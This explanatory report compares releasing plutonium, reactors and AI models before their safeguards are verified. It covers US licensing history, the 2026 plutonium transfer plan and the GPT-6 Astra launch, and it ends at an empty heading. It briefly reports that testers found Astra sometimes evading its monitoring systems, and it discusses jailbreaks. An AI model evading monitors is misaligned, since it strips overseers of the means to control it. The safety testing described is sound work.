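# Releasing Dangerous Nuclear Material and AI Models Before Their Safeguards Are Verified

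## What does it mean to release something dangerous before its safeguards are verified?

Governments, regulators and companies often have to decide whether to allow a dangerous material, plant or computer system before anyone has shown that its safeguards work. Nuclear authorities have faced such decisions since the nuclear industry began, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face them too.

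In June 2026, the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was negotiating with five companies that might receive parts of a stockpile of nearly 20 metric tons of surplus plutonium to turn into reactor fuel. The companies have to submit detailed plans for packaging, moving, storing and guarding the material, and how to secure it was still under negotiation. A final agreement would be the first time the US government has made weapons-grade plutonium available to private companies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. seeks to give weapons-grade plutonium to startups for fuel*.

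In September, OpenAI launched a model named GPT-6 Astra. It was the company's first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's own rules, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The model's protections existed before the launch. OpenAI and outside testers had tried to break them, and OpenAI judged them strong enough to proceed. In the plutonium case, the June announcement transferred no material, and the protection was a requirement to write a plan.

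### Release, safeguard, verification, burden of proof

A release is any step that exposes people outside the controlling group to a hazard. Examples include shipping plutonium to a company, licensing a reactor, starting it up, and opening an AI model to the public. Negotiating over plutonium is not yet a release, and neither is a developer's internal use of its own model. Internal use still carries risks, and OpenAI makes its staff wait to use a model until it has passed an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as its makers intend.

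A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a fence, a backup cooling pump or a filter that stops a model from answering. Nuclear specialists also use the word more narrowly. "IAEA safeguards" are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

Verification is a test or inspection that could show a safeguard to be inadequate, done before the decision that relies on that safeguard. A reviewer who reads a security plan and finds it complete has learned only that the plan is complete. A mock attack on the storage site can reveal that the fence is inadequate. If the attack takes place six months after the plutonium arrives, it may still be very useful, but it cannot have informed the decision to send the plutonium there.

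Verification can also reveal a problem without preventing release. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the systems that monitor it, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI published the finding and launched the model, arguing that it was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. Whether or not that argument is good, OpenAI did test the model's ability to evade monitoring before launching it.

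The burden of proof determines whether a project's developers must show that it is safe enough to proceed or its critics must show that it is dangerous enough to stop. The easiest way to tell who bears the burden is to ask what happens if nobody proves anything. If the law requires a licence, the project cannot proceed. Otherwise it goes ahead, and anyone worried about it has to make the case for stopping it, often without access to the data.

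### Plutonium, enriched uranium and model weights

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium need guarding because most of the work of making a bomb from them is already done. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most readily. The IAEA classes both materials as "direct use" in its safeguards glossary, meaning that they can be made into weapons without further enrichment or a reactor. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into finished weapon components in seven to ten days, and pure plutonium oxide in more than a week. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, the estimate is three to twelve months.

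These times apply to builders who already have workshops, have rehearsed the process and have the non-nuclear parts of the weapon ready. They exclude transport and final assembly. A thief without those preparations would need far longer. But the times are short enough that guards and alarms have to be in place when the material arrives, because an inspection that discovers a loss a month later may be too late.

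The IAEA also defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...", with an allowance for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that this is not the minimum a bomb requires, though people often take it to be. The Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. The American plutonium on offer comes to roughly 2,500 significant quantities by the IAEA's figure and twice that by the Department's.

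With AI, the thing to guard is a file containing the model weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Running it still takes suitable computers, but training, the expensive part, is already done. Many developers host their models, meaning they keep the weights on machines they control and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download.

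Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help breaking into a company's network. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway, perhaps by presenting the request as fiction or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces.

Several developers have written capability thresholds into their policies. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold measures only what the model can do, so crossing it doesn't show whether the stronger safeguards work.

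### Safety and security

Safety means preventing accidents, while security means preventing deliberate harm through theft, sabotage or misuse. The distinction affects how much a test can establish. Engineers can count a pump's failures over many trials and estimate how often it will fail in service, because the pump does not adapt to the tests. A thief or a hacker looks for whatever the testers left out, so evidence about security becomes less reliable over time. A model that withstood every known jailbreak in August may fail against a new one in October. OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and also runs new automated attacks, which is sensible but cannot rule out jailbreaks that nobody has tried yet.

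Safety and security can also conflict. Fire safety calls for doors that open easily from inside, but a guard worried about an insider carrying something out would prefer doors that don't. According to the IAEA's *In nuclear safety and security, what is meant by a cliff edge effect?*, the 2022 edition of the joint glossary on nuclear safety and security is only interim because people in the field, especially on the security side, still use several terms in different ways.

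Misalignment, meaning harmful action by an AI model that no one asked for, fits neither heading well. OpenAI says it built Astra's cyber protections against both misalignment and misuse by people. Misaligned action looks like an accident because nobody intends the harm. But a model that can work around its monitors is much harder to test than a pump, and testers have to treat it somewhat like an adversary.

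### Two possible errors

A decision-maker who does not know whether a safeguard works can release something unsafe or hold back something safe. Requiring stronger proof prevents more unsafe releases but delays more safe projects, and requiring weaker proof does the opposite. Only better evidence reduces both errors, and it takes time and money to get.

Withholding nuclear material or an AI model that is safe does harm. A reactor without fuel produces no electricity, and a capable model kept in the laboratory cannot help people find and repair security flaws. This harm is easy to overlook because the people affected rarely know about it. An unsafe release is more likely to cause an accident that can be tied to a specific time and place. Officials who fear blame may therefore prefer delay, while companies with investors and competitors have many reasons to prefer release.

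Wrongly delaying a release and wrongly going ahead with one are not comparable errors when the harm cannot be undone. If a developer holds back a model for three months and it turns out to be safe, the developer and its customers lose three months of use, but the developer can still release it. If it publishes the weights and the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer cannot take them back. Waiting therefore has value beyond the harm it may prevent, because the developer can still choose to release or withhold the model, provided that someone uses the time to learn more about it.

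This proviso matters because a delay in which no one runs a test only postpones the same uncertain decision. Some losses from delay are also permanent, and holding back usually carries its own risks. Somebody has to guard the surplus plutonium or dispose of it even if companies never receive it. The Department of Energy's previous method was to dilute it and bury it in New Mexico.

An unsafe release can destroy the benefits that justified the hurry. *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* (Clarke, 2026) reports a warning from Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, that hastily deploying reactors with safety and security flaws could lead to a major event that would "set back nuclear energy for a long time".

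### What can be called back

A hosted AI model is probably the easiest thing for an organisation to withdraw after release. The developer can switch it off or tighten its protections while it keeps running. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more requests from users it has flagged as possibly high-risk. But switching a model off does not remove what users have already obtained, such as working attack code. Somebody also has to notice the misuse first, so the developer may act weeks too late.

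A developer cannot switch off a model once its weights are published. Other people have copies on their own machines, where the developer cannot repair a weak safeguard and a skilled user can retrain the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. Theft of the weights has the same result, even though nobody decided to release them. Any claim that releasing a hosted model is reversible therefore depends partly on the security of its weights. OpenAI lists encrypting checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, among its precautions for Astra.

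Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction in seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat and needs cooling long afterwards. Shutting down the reactor also does not bring back radioactive material that has already escaped. The plant stays where it was, however, and inspectors can go there to examine it.

Plutonium can be returned if its container and building are known, but missing plutonium may never be found, and the owner may not even be sure that it is missing. The IAEA separates material in "item form", such as a fuel assembly or a drum that an inspector can count, from bulk material such as powder or liquid. Operators have to weigh and sample bulk material, and every measurement carries some error, so a gap between the books and the stock can mean theft, residue in the pipes or a faulty scale. Of the 19.7 tons of plutonium on offer in the United States, about 15.3 tons are oxide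 and the rest is metal, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Surplus plutonium for power reactor fuel*. The isotope used in weapons has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so decay will not soon remove the danger.

### Five decision patterns

Decisions to go ahead before verification tend to take one of a few forms.

- Staged permission: an authority approves an early step while the safety findings for a later step remain open.
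- Deferred safeguard: the activity goes ahead, and someone promises the protection for a later date.
- Assurance in place of testing: the decision-maker relies on a promise, a document or the operator's own statement where a check was possible.
- Lowered standard: the authority changes the requirement itself, shortly before the decision or because the requirement would have blocked it.
- Restricted release: the owner releases part of a capability, or admits only vetted users, and holds the rest back.

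The labels are descriptive, and more than one can apply to the same decision. The plutonium plan is so far a staged permission, because the Department of Energy chose its negotiating partners before the protection plans were settled. The Department promises "strict independent oversight". If plutonium moved before that oversight existed, the plan would also include a deferred safeguard.

None of the five is wrong in itself. It makes little sense to demand final security arrangements for a building that no one has designed. Staged permission does no harm if the authority remains free to refuse the next stage, though it may be less free to refuse once a company has spent its investors' money. A standard may deserve to be lowered because it never served a purpose. Restricted release to a few users who have agreed to be monitored can help gather evidence. Each case depends on how bad the harm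 could be during the gap and whether anyone could still stop it.

### How much evidence, and who decides

Nobody can prove a safeguard perfect, because tests cover only some of the conditions and attacks it may face. The IAEA openly accepts this and plans its safeguards around a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of nuclear material within a given period. To illustrate how intensive an inspection might be, its glossary describes a check on fresh fuel with a 50 percent chance of catching gross defects. It is therefore more useful to ask how much evidence is enough for a particular release.

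The answer depends partly on money. Moore explains that halving the significant quantity for plutonium, from 8 kg to 4 kg, would require inspectors to visit about twice as often. The agency is short of funds, so any change becomes a political dispute among its member states. Moore says there is arguably a hole in the system if enough material for a weapon can disappear undetected under the current values. The standard for AI is even less definite. OpenAI's overview reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than the previous model did. That is encouraging, but Astra is also more dangerous if jailbroken, and a comparison with its predecessor cannot show that the improvement was large enough.

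Whether safeguards count as verified also depends on who judges them. The Department of Energy holds the plutonium, wants companies to use it, and can authorise their facilities itself. The American Nuclear Society reports that, under terms the department published in October 2025, those facilities do not at first need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear plants. OpenAI wrote the policy that contains the Critical threshold, rated Astra under it, and judged the protections sufficient. Both organisations may have judged well, but each was deciding whether its own evidence was good enough for a step it already wanted to take.

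## When does nuclear regulation let a project start with safety questions still open?

American law lets a company start building a nuclear plant while questions about its safety remain open, but generally requires those questions to be resolved before the plant starts running.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires two approvals for a nuclear plant. A company first gets a construction permit, then asks for an operating licence when it has finished the plant. Under *42 USC 2235* (OpenJurist), the permit sets an earliest and a latest completion date, and it expires if the company misses the later one without good cause. The company must also update its original application before it can get the licence. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made both decisions until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

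Staged permission lets a company start building a reactor while some safety questions are still open. This suited the 1950s, when most reactor designs were new and engineers expected to answer some of those questions through research during construction. A construction site has no fuel in it, so the construction permit exposes nobody to radiation, though the company is risking its money.

### What can wait

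The test for a construction permit is in section 50.35 of the NRC's regulations (10 CFR 50.35). It applies when a company cannot yet supply all the technical information for a complete design. The NRC may still issue the permit if it finds four things:

1. The applicant has described the proposed design, including its main engineering criteria, and has identified the major features that protect the public.
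2. The final safety analysis report will supply any further information that the safety analysis needs and that, in the wording on FindLaw, "can reasonably be left for later consideration".
3. The applicant has described any safety features that still need research and development, and will carry out a research programme reasonably designed to resolve the questions about them.
4. There is reasonable assurance that the research will resolve those questions by the latest completion date, and that the company can build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public.

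The fourth condition is the most demanding because the regulator has to predict that research will succeed on time, before anyone knows the answer. The regulation does not list which safety questions can wait.

The permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that approval and gets it. Under the regulation, the NRC also cannot issue an operating licence until it has the final report and finds that the finished design gives reasonable assurance of safety. The burden of proof therefore stays with the company. The test is still in use, and the NRC repeated it almost word for word in Part 53, its new rules for advanced reactors, as the text on CustomsMobile shows.

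### Fermi 1

The first serious challenge to this system concerned a plant on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from central Detroit and 30 from central Toledo. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities and manufacturers, applied to build a fast breeder reactor there. A fast breeder uses fast neutrons and can make more fuel than it consumes. This one, later named Fermi 1, would use liquid sodium as coolant.

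The AEC asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, for an opinion. Two months before the application, the core of a small experimental fast reactor in Idaho had partly melted during a test, and nobody had fully explained why the reactor's power had been unstable. The committee also wanted to know whether melting fuel could slump into a more reactive shape and set off a larger burst of energy, and whether the containment building would withstand one. In June 1956 it told the AEC there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without public hazard. It doubted the answers would arrive in time unless the AEC expanded its own research on fast reactors.

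The AEC kept the letter from the public and issued the permit in August. Under the permit, the company could get an operating licence only if its final hazards report showed that the finished design gave reasonable assurance that operation would not endanger the public (U.S. Supreme Court, 1961). Congress disliked the secrecy, and in 1957 it made the advisory committee permanent by law and required the committee to publish its reports.

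Three labour unions with members in the area intervened. According to the appeals court's account on Justia, they feared that once the company had spent $45 million, the AEC would license the plant "without proper consideration" of public safety. The AEC held long hearings, took evidence from several members of the advisory committee, and reaffirmed the permit in May 1959. The next year, the federal appeals court in Washington set the permit aside.

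In June 1961, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 7–2 in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers*. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, read the Act as requiring two separate safety findings. The AEC must make a definitive finding before a reactor operates, so its earlier finding, before construction, can rest on less evidence. He noted that Congress had known of the AEC's practice for years and had not changed it. The company had accepted that it was building at its own risk and might lose everything it spent.

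Justice Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Black. He cited the Senate debate on the Act, in which Senator Hickenlooper, who was in charge of the bill, told a colleague that a licence and a construction permit "are the same thing". Cetient's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* reproduces the exchange. Douglas concluded that Congress had meant the AEC to settle safety before construction. He also argued that by the time a plant is finished and millions have been spent on it, the momentum is on the applicant's side, and "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

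Brennan replied that the AEC had no right to count the company's investment in favour of a licence, and that the Court would not assume the AEC would break the law. But this is a weak reply to Douglas, who was predicting that officials would feel the pressure whatever the law said.

An early AEC paper on construction permits, held in the NRC's files, notes that existing permits let a company finish building before it submits the additional hazards information. The paper proposes reports during construction, with a power to suspend the permit or stop spending on a particular part of the plant until the company has solved the problem. These reviews would keep the two-step system, but less money would have been spent by the time a problem was found.

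### Does the accident settle the argument?

Fermi 1 started its first chain reaction in 1963. On 5 October 1966, radiation alarms sounded in the containment building while operators were raising the reactor's power, and the operators shut it down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. The operators found no abnormal release to the environment. They took a long time to find the cause, a zirconium plate that had come loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium coolant. Designers had added such plates late in the project, by most accounts as an extra precaution in case the core melted. The plant restarted in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

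The accident has little bearing on the question before the Court, which was whether the AEC had to make its full safety finding before construction or could wait until operation. The AEC had made that finding by 1966 and its review missed a loose part, but this doesn't show that the same review would have caught the problem ten years earlier, before anyone had designed the part. Settling the whole design first might have discouraged late additions, but that is a fairly weak reason to impose a rule on every reactor. People who opposed the permit in 1956 could still feel vindicated, since the advisory committee had worried about melting fuel and fuel had melted. However, the melted fuel did not gather and cause a much larger burst of energy, which was the committee's particular fear.

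The rest of the licensing record is a better test of Douglas's prediction. For decades, neither the AEC nor the NRC issued a final refusal of an operating licence for a finished power plant. An NRC licensing board did refuse one to the Byron plant in Illinois in January 1984 over doubts about the quality of the work, but the plant got its licence later that year after further inspections and hearings. This record could reflect the momentum Douglas described, or an honest regulator that lets companies correct their mistakes and try again. A large investment did not guarantee a licence, either. In 1982 the NRC stopped safety-related construction at the almost complete Zimmer plant in Ohio over poor quality control, and the owners eventually turned it into a coal plant. The record makes Douglas's worry plausible, but it doesn't show how often, if ever, a company's investment changed a decision.

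### Five percent power

The NRC also divides the second step. A plant normally can't run at full power until state and local authorities have workable plans to protect people off the site, for example by evacuating them. Under 10 CFR 50.47(d), which dates from 1982, the NRC can let a company load fuel and test the reactor at up to 5 percent of its rated power before federal officials have approved those off-site plans. The company's on-site emergency arrangements still have to pass review.

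The justification is that a reactor is less hazardous at low power. It builds up far fewer of the radioactive products that would harm people in an accident, and its fuel gives off much less heat after shutdown, so operators have more time to respond. The missing protection matters mainly in a large release, which is much less likely at 5 percent power. This lower hazard is a better reason to postpone a protection than a tight schedule is.

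Still, allowing a reactor to start early can be expensive even without an accident. The Shoreham plant on Long Island got a low-power licence in 1985, while the surrounding county was refusing to take part in emergency planning, arguing that no plan could evacuate the island in time. Shoreham ran briefly at low power but never entered commercial service, and its owner agreed to give it up in 1989. The NRC judged low-power testing safe enough, and perhaps it was, but the tests had made the reactor radioactive, so the plant needed an expensive nuclear cleanup instead of an ordinary demolition.

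### One licence instead of two

Companies also complained that, under two-step licensing, they could spend billions on a plant and then face new requirements or hearings just before start-up. In 1989 the NRC offered an alternative in 10 CFR Part 52, which lets a company apply for a combined licence to build a plant and, if certain conditions are met, operate it. The NRC reviews an essentially complete design before the company builds the plant, and it can approve a standard design once for use at many sites.

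That means most of the safety argument happens before construction, roughly as Douglas wanted, though the motive was to protect investors. The NRC must still check that the builders have built the approved plant. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with acceptance criteria, and the NRC must find that the plant meets all the criteria before the company can load fuel. Opponents can get a hearing at that stage only if they make an initial showing that the plant does not or will not meet a criterion and that this affects safety.

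The two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first to go through the whole process. They got their combined licences in 2012, and the NRC made its finding for the first of them in August 2022. The method worked in that nobody reopened the basic safety case at the end. It did not prevent long delays or a huge cost overrun, and the builders had to request many licence changes as they found that they could not or did not want to build exactly what had been licensed.

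A combined licence requires a mature design, which developers of new reactor types often don't have. Several have gone back to construction permits instead. Congress has meanwhile shortened the combined licence process by setting a 25-month deadline for final decisions on some of these licences, according to the statute on Counsel Stack.

### Spent fuel

None of these licences settled what would happen to the spent fuel. It remains hazardous for many thousands of years, and the first commercial plants opened on the assumption that the government would find a permanent place for it. In 1977 the NRC refused a request to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that disposal would be safe. It said it would not keep licensing them if it lacked reasonable confidence that the fuel would be safely disposed of in due course.

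In *Minnesota v. NRC* (1979), opponents challenged the NRC's decision to let two plants pack more spent fuel into their storage pools. The appeals court in Washington let the decision stand but told the NRC to consider whether there was reasonable assurance of an off-site solution by 2007 to 2009, when the plants' licences would expire, and if not, whether the fuel could stay safely at the plants. The NRC responded with a series of general findings, known as Waste Confidence, which it then relied on in individual licensing cases.

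| Year | When the NRC expected a repository | How long it judged storage safe after a reactor's licence expired |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007 to 2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

Between 1984 and 1990, the NRC pushed back its expected date for a repository by more than 15 years, and by 2010 it no longer gave a date. The administration had just tried to withdraw the licence application for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the only site under consideration.

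The Supreme Court had earlier made it hard to challenge predictions of this kind. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), it upheld without dissent an NRC rule that required licensing boards to assume that buried waste would release nothing significant into the environment, although the NRC had admitted that this was uncertain. Justice O'Connor wrote that judges must generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions within its special expertise. Judges are poorly placed to redo such calculations, but deference also means that an agency's forecast can support decades of licences with little outside testing.

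An appeals court set a limit in *New York v. NRC* (2012), when it threw out the NRC's 2010 findings. The court objected that the NRC had never examined the environmental effects of failing to build a repository, even though that failure was plainly possible. The NRC had also studied past leaks from fuel pools without properly considering future ones. It had dismissed fires in the pools as improbable without examining how bad they would be, though even an improbable fire can matter if the damage could be very large.

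The NRC then stopped issuing final reactor licences that depended on the findings while its staff spent about two years on the missing analysis. The Continued Storage rule of 2014 no longer relies on a promised opening date. Its environmental study covers storage for 60 years after a reactor's licensed life, for another century after that, and indefinitely if no repository ever opens. The study assumes that the storage casks will be replaced about every hundred years and that institutions able to maintain them will survive. An appeals court upheld the rule in 2016. The rule is more honest than its predecessors because it considers what happens if no repository opens, but its assumption about institutions is at least as bold as any of the old dates.

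As of 2026 the United States has no repository for commercial spent fuel, which is stored in pools and casks at plants around the country, including some that closed long ago. The NRC's engineering forecast has held up well, and dry casks have an excellent safety record so far, but the NRC was repeatedly wrong in predicting that the political system would produce a repository.

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the Department of Energy signed contracts with the utilities to start taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. It never did, and courts have made the government pay the utilities' extra storage costs. The government has paid more than $10 billion and expects to owe tens of billions more. The money comes from taxpayers, not from the fund the utilities paid into for disposal. Licensing reactors before disposal was settled has therefore passed much of the cost to people who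 had no say in the decision.

### Three reactors by the Fourth of July

The newest American pilot programme leaves the NRC out of the first stage. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy. One of them, the Federal Register's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), attributed the shortage of new reactors to "overregulated complacency". It directed the Energy Secretary to create the programme outside the national laboratories and to approve at least three reactors. The goal was for each to reach criticality, the point at which its chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary.

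The pilot programme relies on an exemption in the Atomic Energy Act for reactors built under contract with the U.S. Department of Energy and for its account. Under the order, the pilot reactors count as research because they will not sell electricity. According to POWER, the exemption had mostly been used at government sites, and the programme extends it to privately controlled ones. In August 2025 the Department chose 11 projects from ten companies, according to its *Reactor Pilot Program* page. The companies pay for their own reactors.

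The U.S. Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025) sets out the stages of the Department's own process. A company signs a contract and then agrees with the Department on which safety requirements apply. It submits a preliminary safety analysis roughly halfway through the design and a final one later. A privately funded company may begin construction as soon as the law permits, but it must pass a readiness review and get approval to start up before it brings more than a threshold quantity of nuclear material into the plant. In NRC licensing, too, the decisive check comes before the hazard is present.

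The Energy Secretary approves the start-up of a new reactor, unless that authority has been passed down. The president also told the Secretary to get three reactors running by a particular day. Each applicant gets a team to help speed its application, and the team's members report directly to the Secretary. *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that about 30 Department experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing the designs. These reviewers may well have resisted any pressure, but the arrangement put them under more of it than an NRC reviewer normally faces.

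By the deadline, four reactors had gone critical. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) lists them:

- Antares Nuclear's Mark-0, at Idaho National Laboratory, on 4 June
- Valar Atomics' Ward 250, at a state energy laboratory in Utah, on 18 June
- Deployable Energy's Unity, at Idaho National Laboratory, on 30 June
- Aalo Atomics' test reactor, at Idaho National Laboratory, at 12:20 a.m. on 4 July

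Energy Secretary Chris Wright declared the goal exceeded in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of July 4th Goal* (2026), saying "President Trump asked for three" and "we have surpassed that ask". The count of four is generous, because Unity came through a successor scheme rather than the pilot programme, and three of the four reactors stood on the site of a national laboratory, though the programme's stated aim was reactors outside the laboratories. Oklo's Groves-1, in Texas, went critical in August, the first in the programme to do so on private land. *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, counted seven criticalities for the year by late November, including two experiments at a government centre in Nevada that were outside the pilot schemes.

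It was still very fast. Kathryn Huff, who ran the Department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that research reactors typically take at least two years from the start of construction. Aalo says it took eight months. But Unity and Aalo's reactor reached criticality at zero power, producing almost no heat, and Ward 250 was making only tens of kilowatts at the end of June. The argument for low-power testing applies here too, because a tiny reactor at very low power can do far less harm than a commercial plant and can reasonably start with less protection. Starting one at such low power also shows little about how its cooling or shielding will perform over years at full power. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations" in Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026).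 Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer at a company outside the programme, welcomed it in the same report, saying that after four decades of talk, companies were at last building small reactors and could find out whether there was a market for them.

### The rewritten orders

To meet the deadline, the Department also rewrote its requirements. These are set out in internal directives, called orders, which cover nearly everything about its reactors, from safety systems to guards, and which it can change without public comment. It began rewriting them in the summer of 2025 and shared the new versions with the companies. The public learned of the changes in January 2026, when Brumfiel reported on more than a dozen new orders he had obtained. These were about a third as long as the ones they replaced, cutting over 750 pages in total.

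Several of the cuts concern safety. The new orders drop the principle that operators should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. They no longer require a designated engineer for each critical safety system, or the "best available technology" to keep radioactive discharges out of water supplies. An earlier order prohibited most radioactive discharges into sewers not owned by the federal government, while the new one advises that they "should be avoided". A worker can also receive a higher dose before the Department has to open an accident investigation.

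The U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025) condenses seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, into one 23-page order. It still requires a security plan for every site and tests of the guard force's main jobs, but it leaves much of the detail to each site, including the size and equipment of the attacking force that guards should expect. The company sends its plan to a federal security official, who must consult experts in several other offices. The plan counts as approved if the official doesn't object in writing within five business days.

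The five-day rule matters more than the page count. Long rules can be padded, so the drop from 500 pages to 23 doesn't show how much protection for uranium was lost. But under the five-day rule, the plan a company writes takes effect unless an official shows within a week that something is wrong with it. If the reviewers are ill, busy or slow to answer one another, the plan can be approved without anyone having examined it properly. Lyman objects that the new requirements let companies "write their own ticket" on security, and he is especially worried because several of the designs use uranium that is more highly enriched than the fuel in ordinary reactors.

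The Department denies that it has weakened protection. According to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), it described the rewriting as an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews "while maintaining safety and security standards", and it has called the deleted rules unnecessary. Huff, one of its critics, thinks the dose principle is worth reconsidering because regulators have often applied it too strictly. But she wanted a public debate about the changes, which she called "very clearly a loosening". Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump dismissed, doubted that the cuts would save time, because detailed rules tell companies how to comply.

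This was a lowered standard as this report uses the term, because the Department changed the requirements to make a deadline possible. Some of the old requirements may have been worth removing, but the Department's decision would be easier to defend if it had first published an analysis of what each one contributed. It released the orders in February 2026, after the press had described them. That month it also excluded the new reactors from a law that typically required a public, written assessment of what an accident might do (Michigan Public, 2026).

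### From test reactor to commercial licence

The companies want to sell reactors, and they will generally need NRC approval to do so. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse analyses and test data from reactors authorised by the Energy or War Departments (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Guidance to speed up the reviews followed in November. This is sensible if the data are good, because running a reactor for months can settle questions that can't be settled from a design on paper.

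The risk is that the NRC will treat the earlier approval as evidence in itself. A measured temperature is useful whoever authorised the test, but a judgement that the shielding or the security plan was adequate depends on the requirements behind it, and the Department's were looser and partly negotiable. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which reviewed the Department's process, expects that the NRC may again raise safety concerns that the Department resolved for the first reactor. If it does, the pilot programme will have worked as a true first stage. But in the same month as the guidance, the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) noted. In 1956, the AEC had withheld the same committee's doubts about Fermi 1.

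In August 2026 the Department extended its rewriting well beyond test reactors, revising 46 directives and cancelling four others that govern its national laboratories, nuclear production plants and other sites. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the Department, asked its inspector general on 20 November to investigate. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they ask which safety assessments or risk analyses the Department carried out to justify the changes, and whether it rigorously checked that the changes preserve safety.

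## How has nuclear material been promised or handed over before its protection was checked?

For decades the US government shipped uranium suitable for bombs to foreign research reactors. It relied at first on written promises of peaceful use, and later on written promises to guard the uranium as well. American inspectors can return to a reactor in the United States if they doubt what its owner has told them, but they generally have no such right over nuclear material sent abroad.

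### Uranium for research reactors

President Eisenhower launched the Atoms for Peace policy in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The United States would share civilian nuclear technology, and recipient countries would promise not to use it for weapons. From 1955 it signed agreements to supply research reactors and their fuel. At first it kept the fuel below 20 percent enrichment. But a small core produces more neutrons if its fuel is more highly enriched, and by the 1960s the United States was exporting uranium enriched to about 93 percent, the grade it used in its own weapons.

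The early agreements dealt mainly with peaceful use and included little about physical security. The IAEA issued its first recommendations on physical protection in 1972. In 1978, after much of the uranium had already left the United States, Congress required new cooperation agreements to include the partner country's guarantee that it would maintain adequate security.

In a 2011 report, GAO-11-920, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the agreements gave American officials no specific right to inspect security at foreign sites and did not require partners to report routinely where the material was. The responsible agencies had no complete, current inventory. When Congress asked them in 1992 to account for the highly enriched uranium sent abroad, they estimated the total at 17,500 kg but could verify the location of only 1,160 kg,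 less than 7 percent.

The rest was not necessarily missing, since much of it had gone to France and Germany, where European and IAEA inspectors kept accounts, and reactors had used up some of it. But the American government could not tell from its own records where the material was, so it could not have known which sites most needed a visit.

US teams made 55 visits to foreign sites between 1994 and 2010, with the host governments' agreement, and found that security met the IAEA's guidelines about half the time. The true proportion across all sites could be higher or lower, because the teams had not systematically visited the countries holding the most dangerous quantities and had not always returned promptly to sites that fell short. The finding is still a poor result for a system based on guarantees, because a government could have sincerely promised adequate security even though a few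 armed men could enter its reactor building.

GAO recommended that the agencies compile an inventory and seek access rights in future agreements. The agencies generally disagreed and called the recommendations unnecessary. IAEA inspectors check nuclear material in these countries to find out whether the government has diverted it, but they do not test whether the guards could stop a thief.

A government's promise may also lapse when that government falls. In 1967 the United States supplied about 5 kg of highly enriched uranium for a research reactor in Tehran. After the 1979 revolution, the United States had no practical way to get the material back.

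Since the 1990s, American officials have brought home a good deal of the exported uranium and helped reactor operators switch to fuel that is harder to use in a bomb. Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says the government has probably spent billions of dollars removing highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium from countries that do not need them (Kovac 2026, *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*).

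### India's CIRUS reactor

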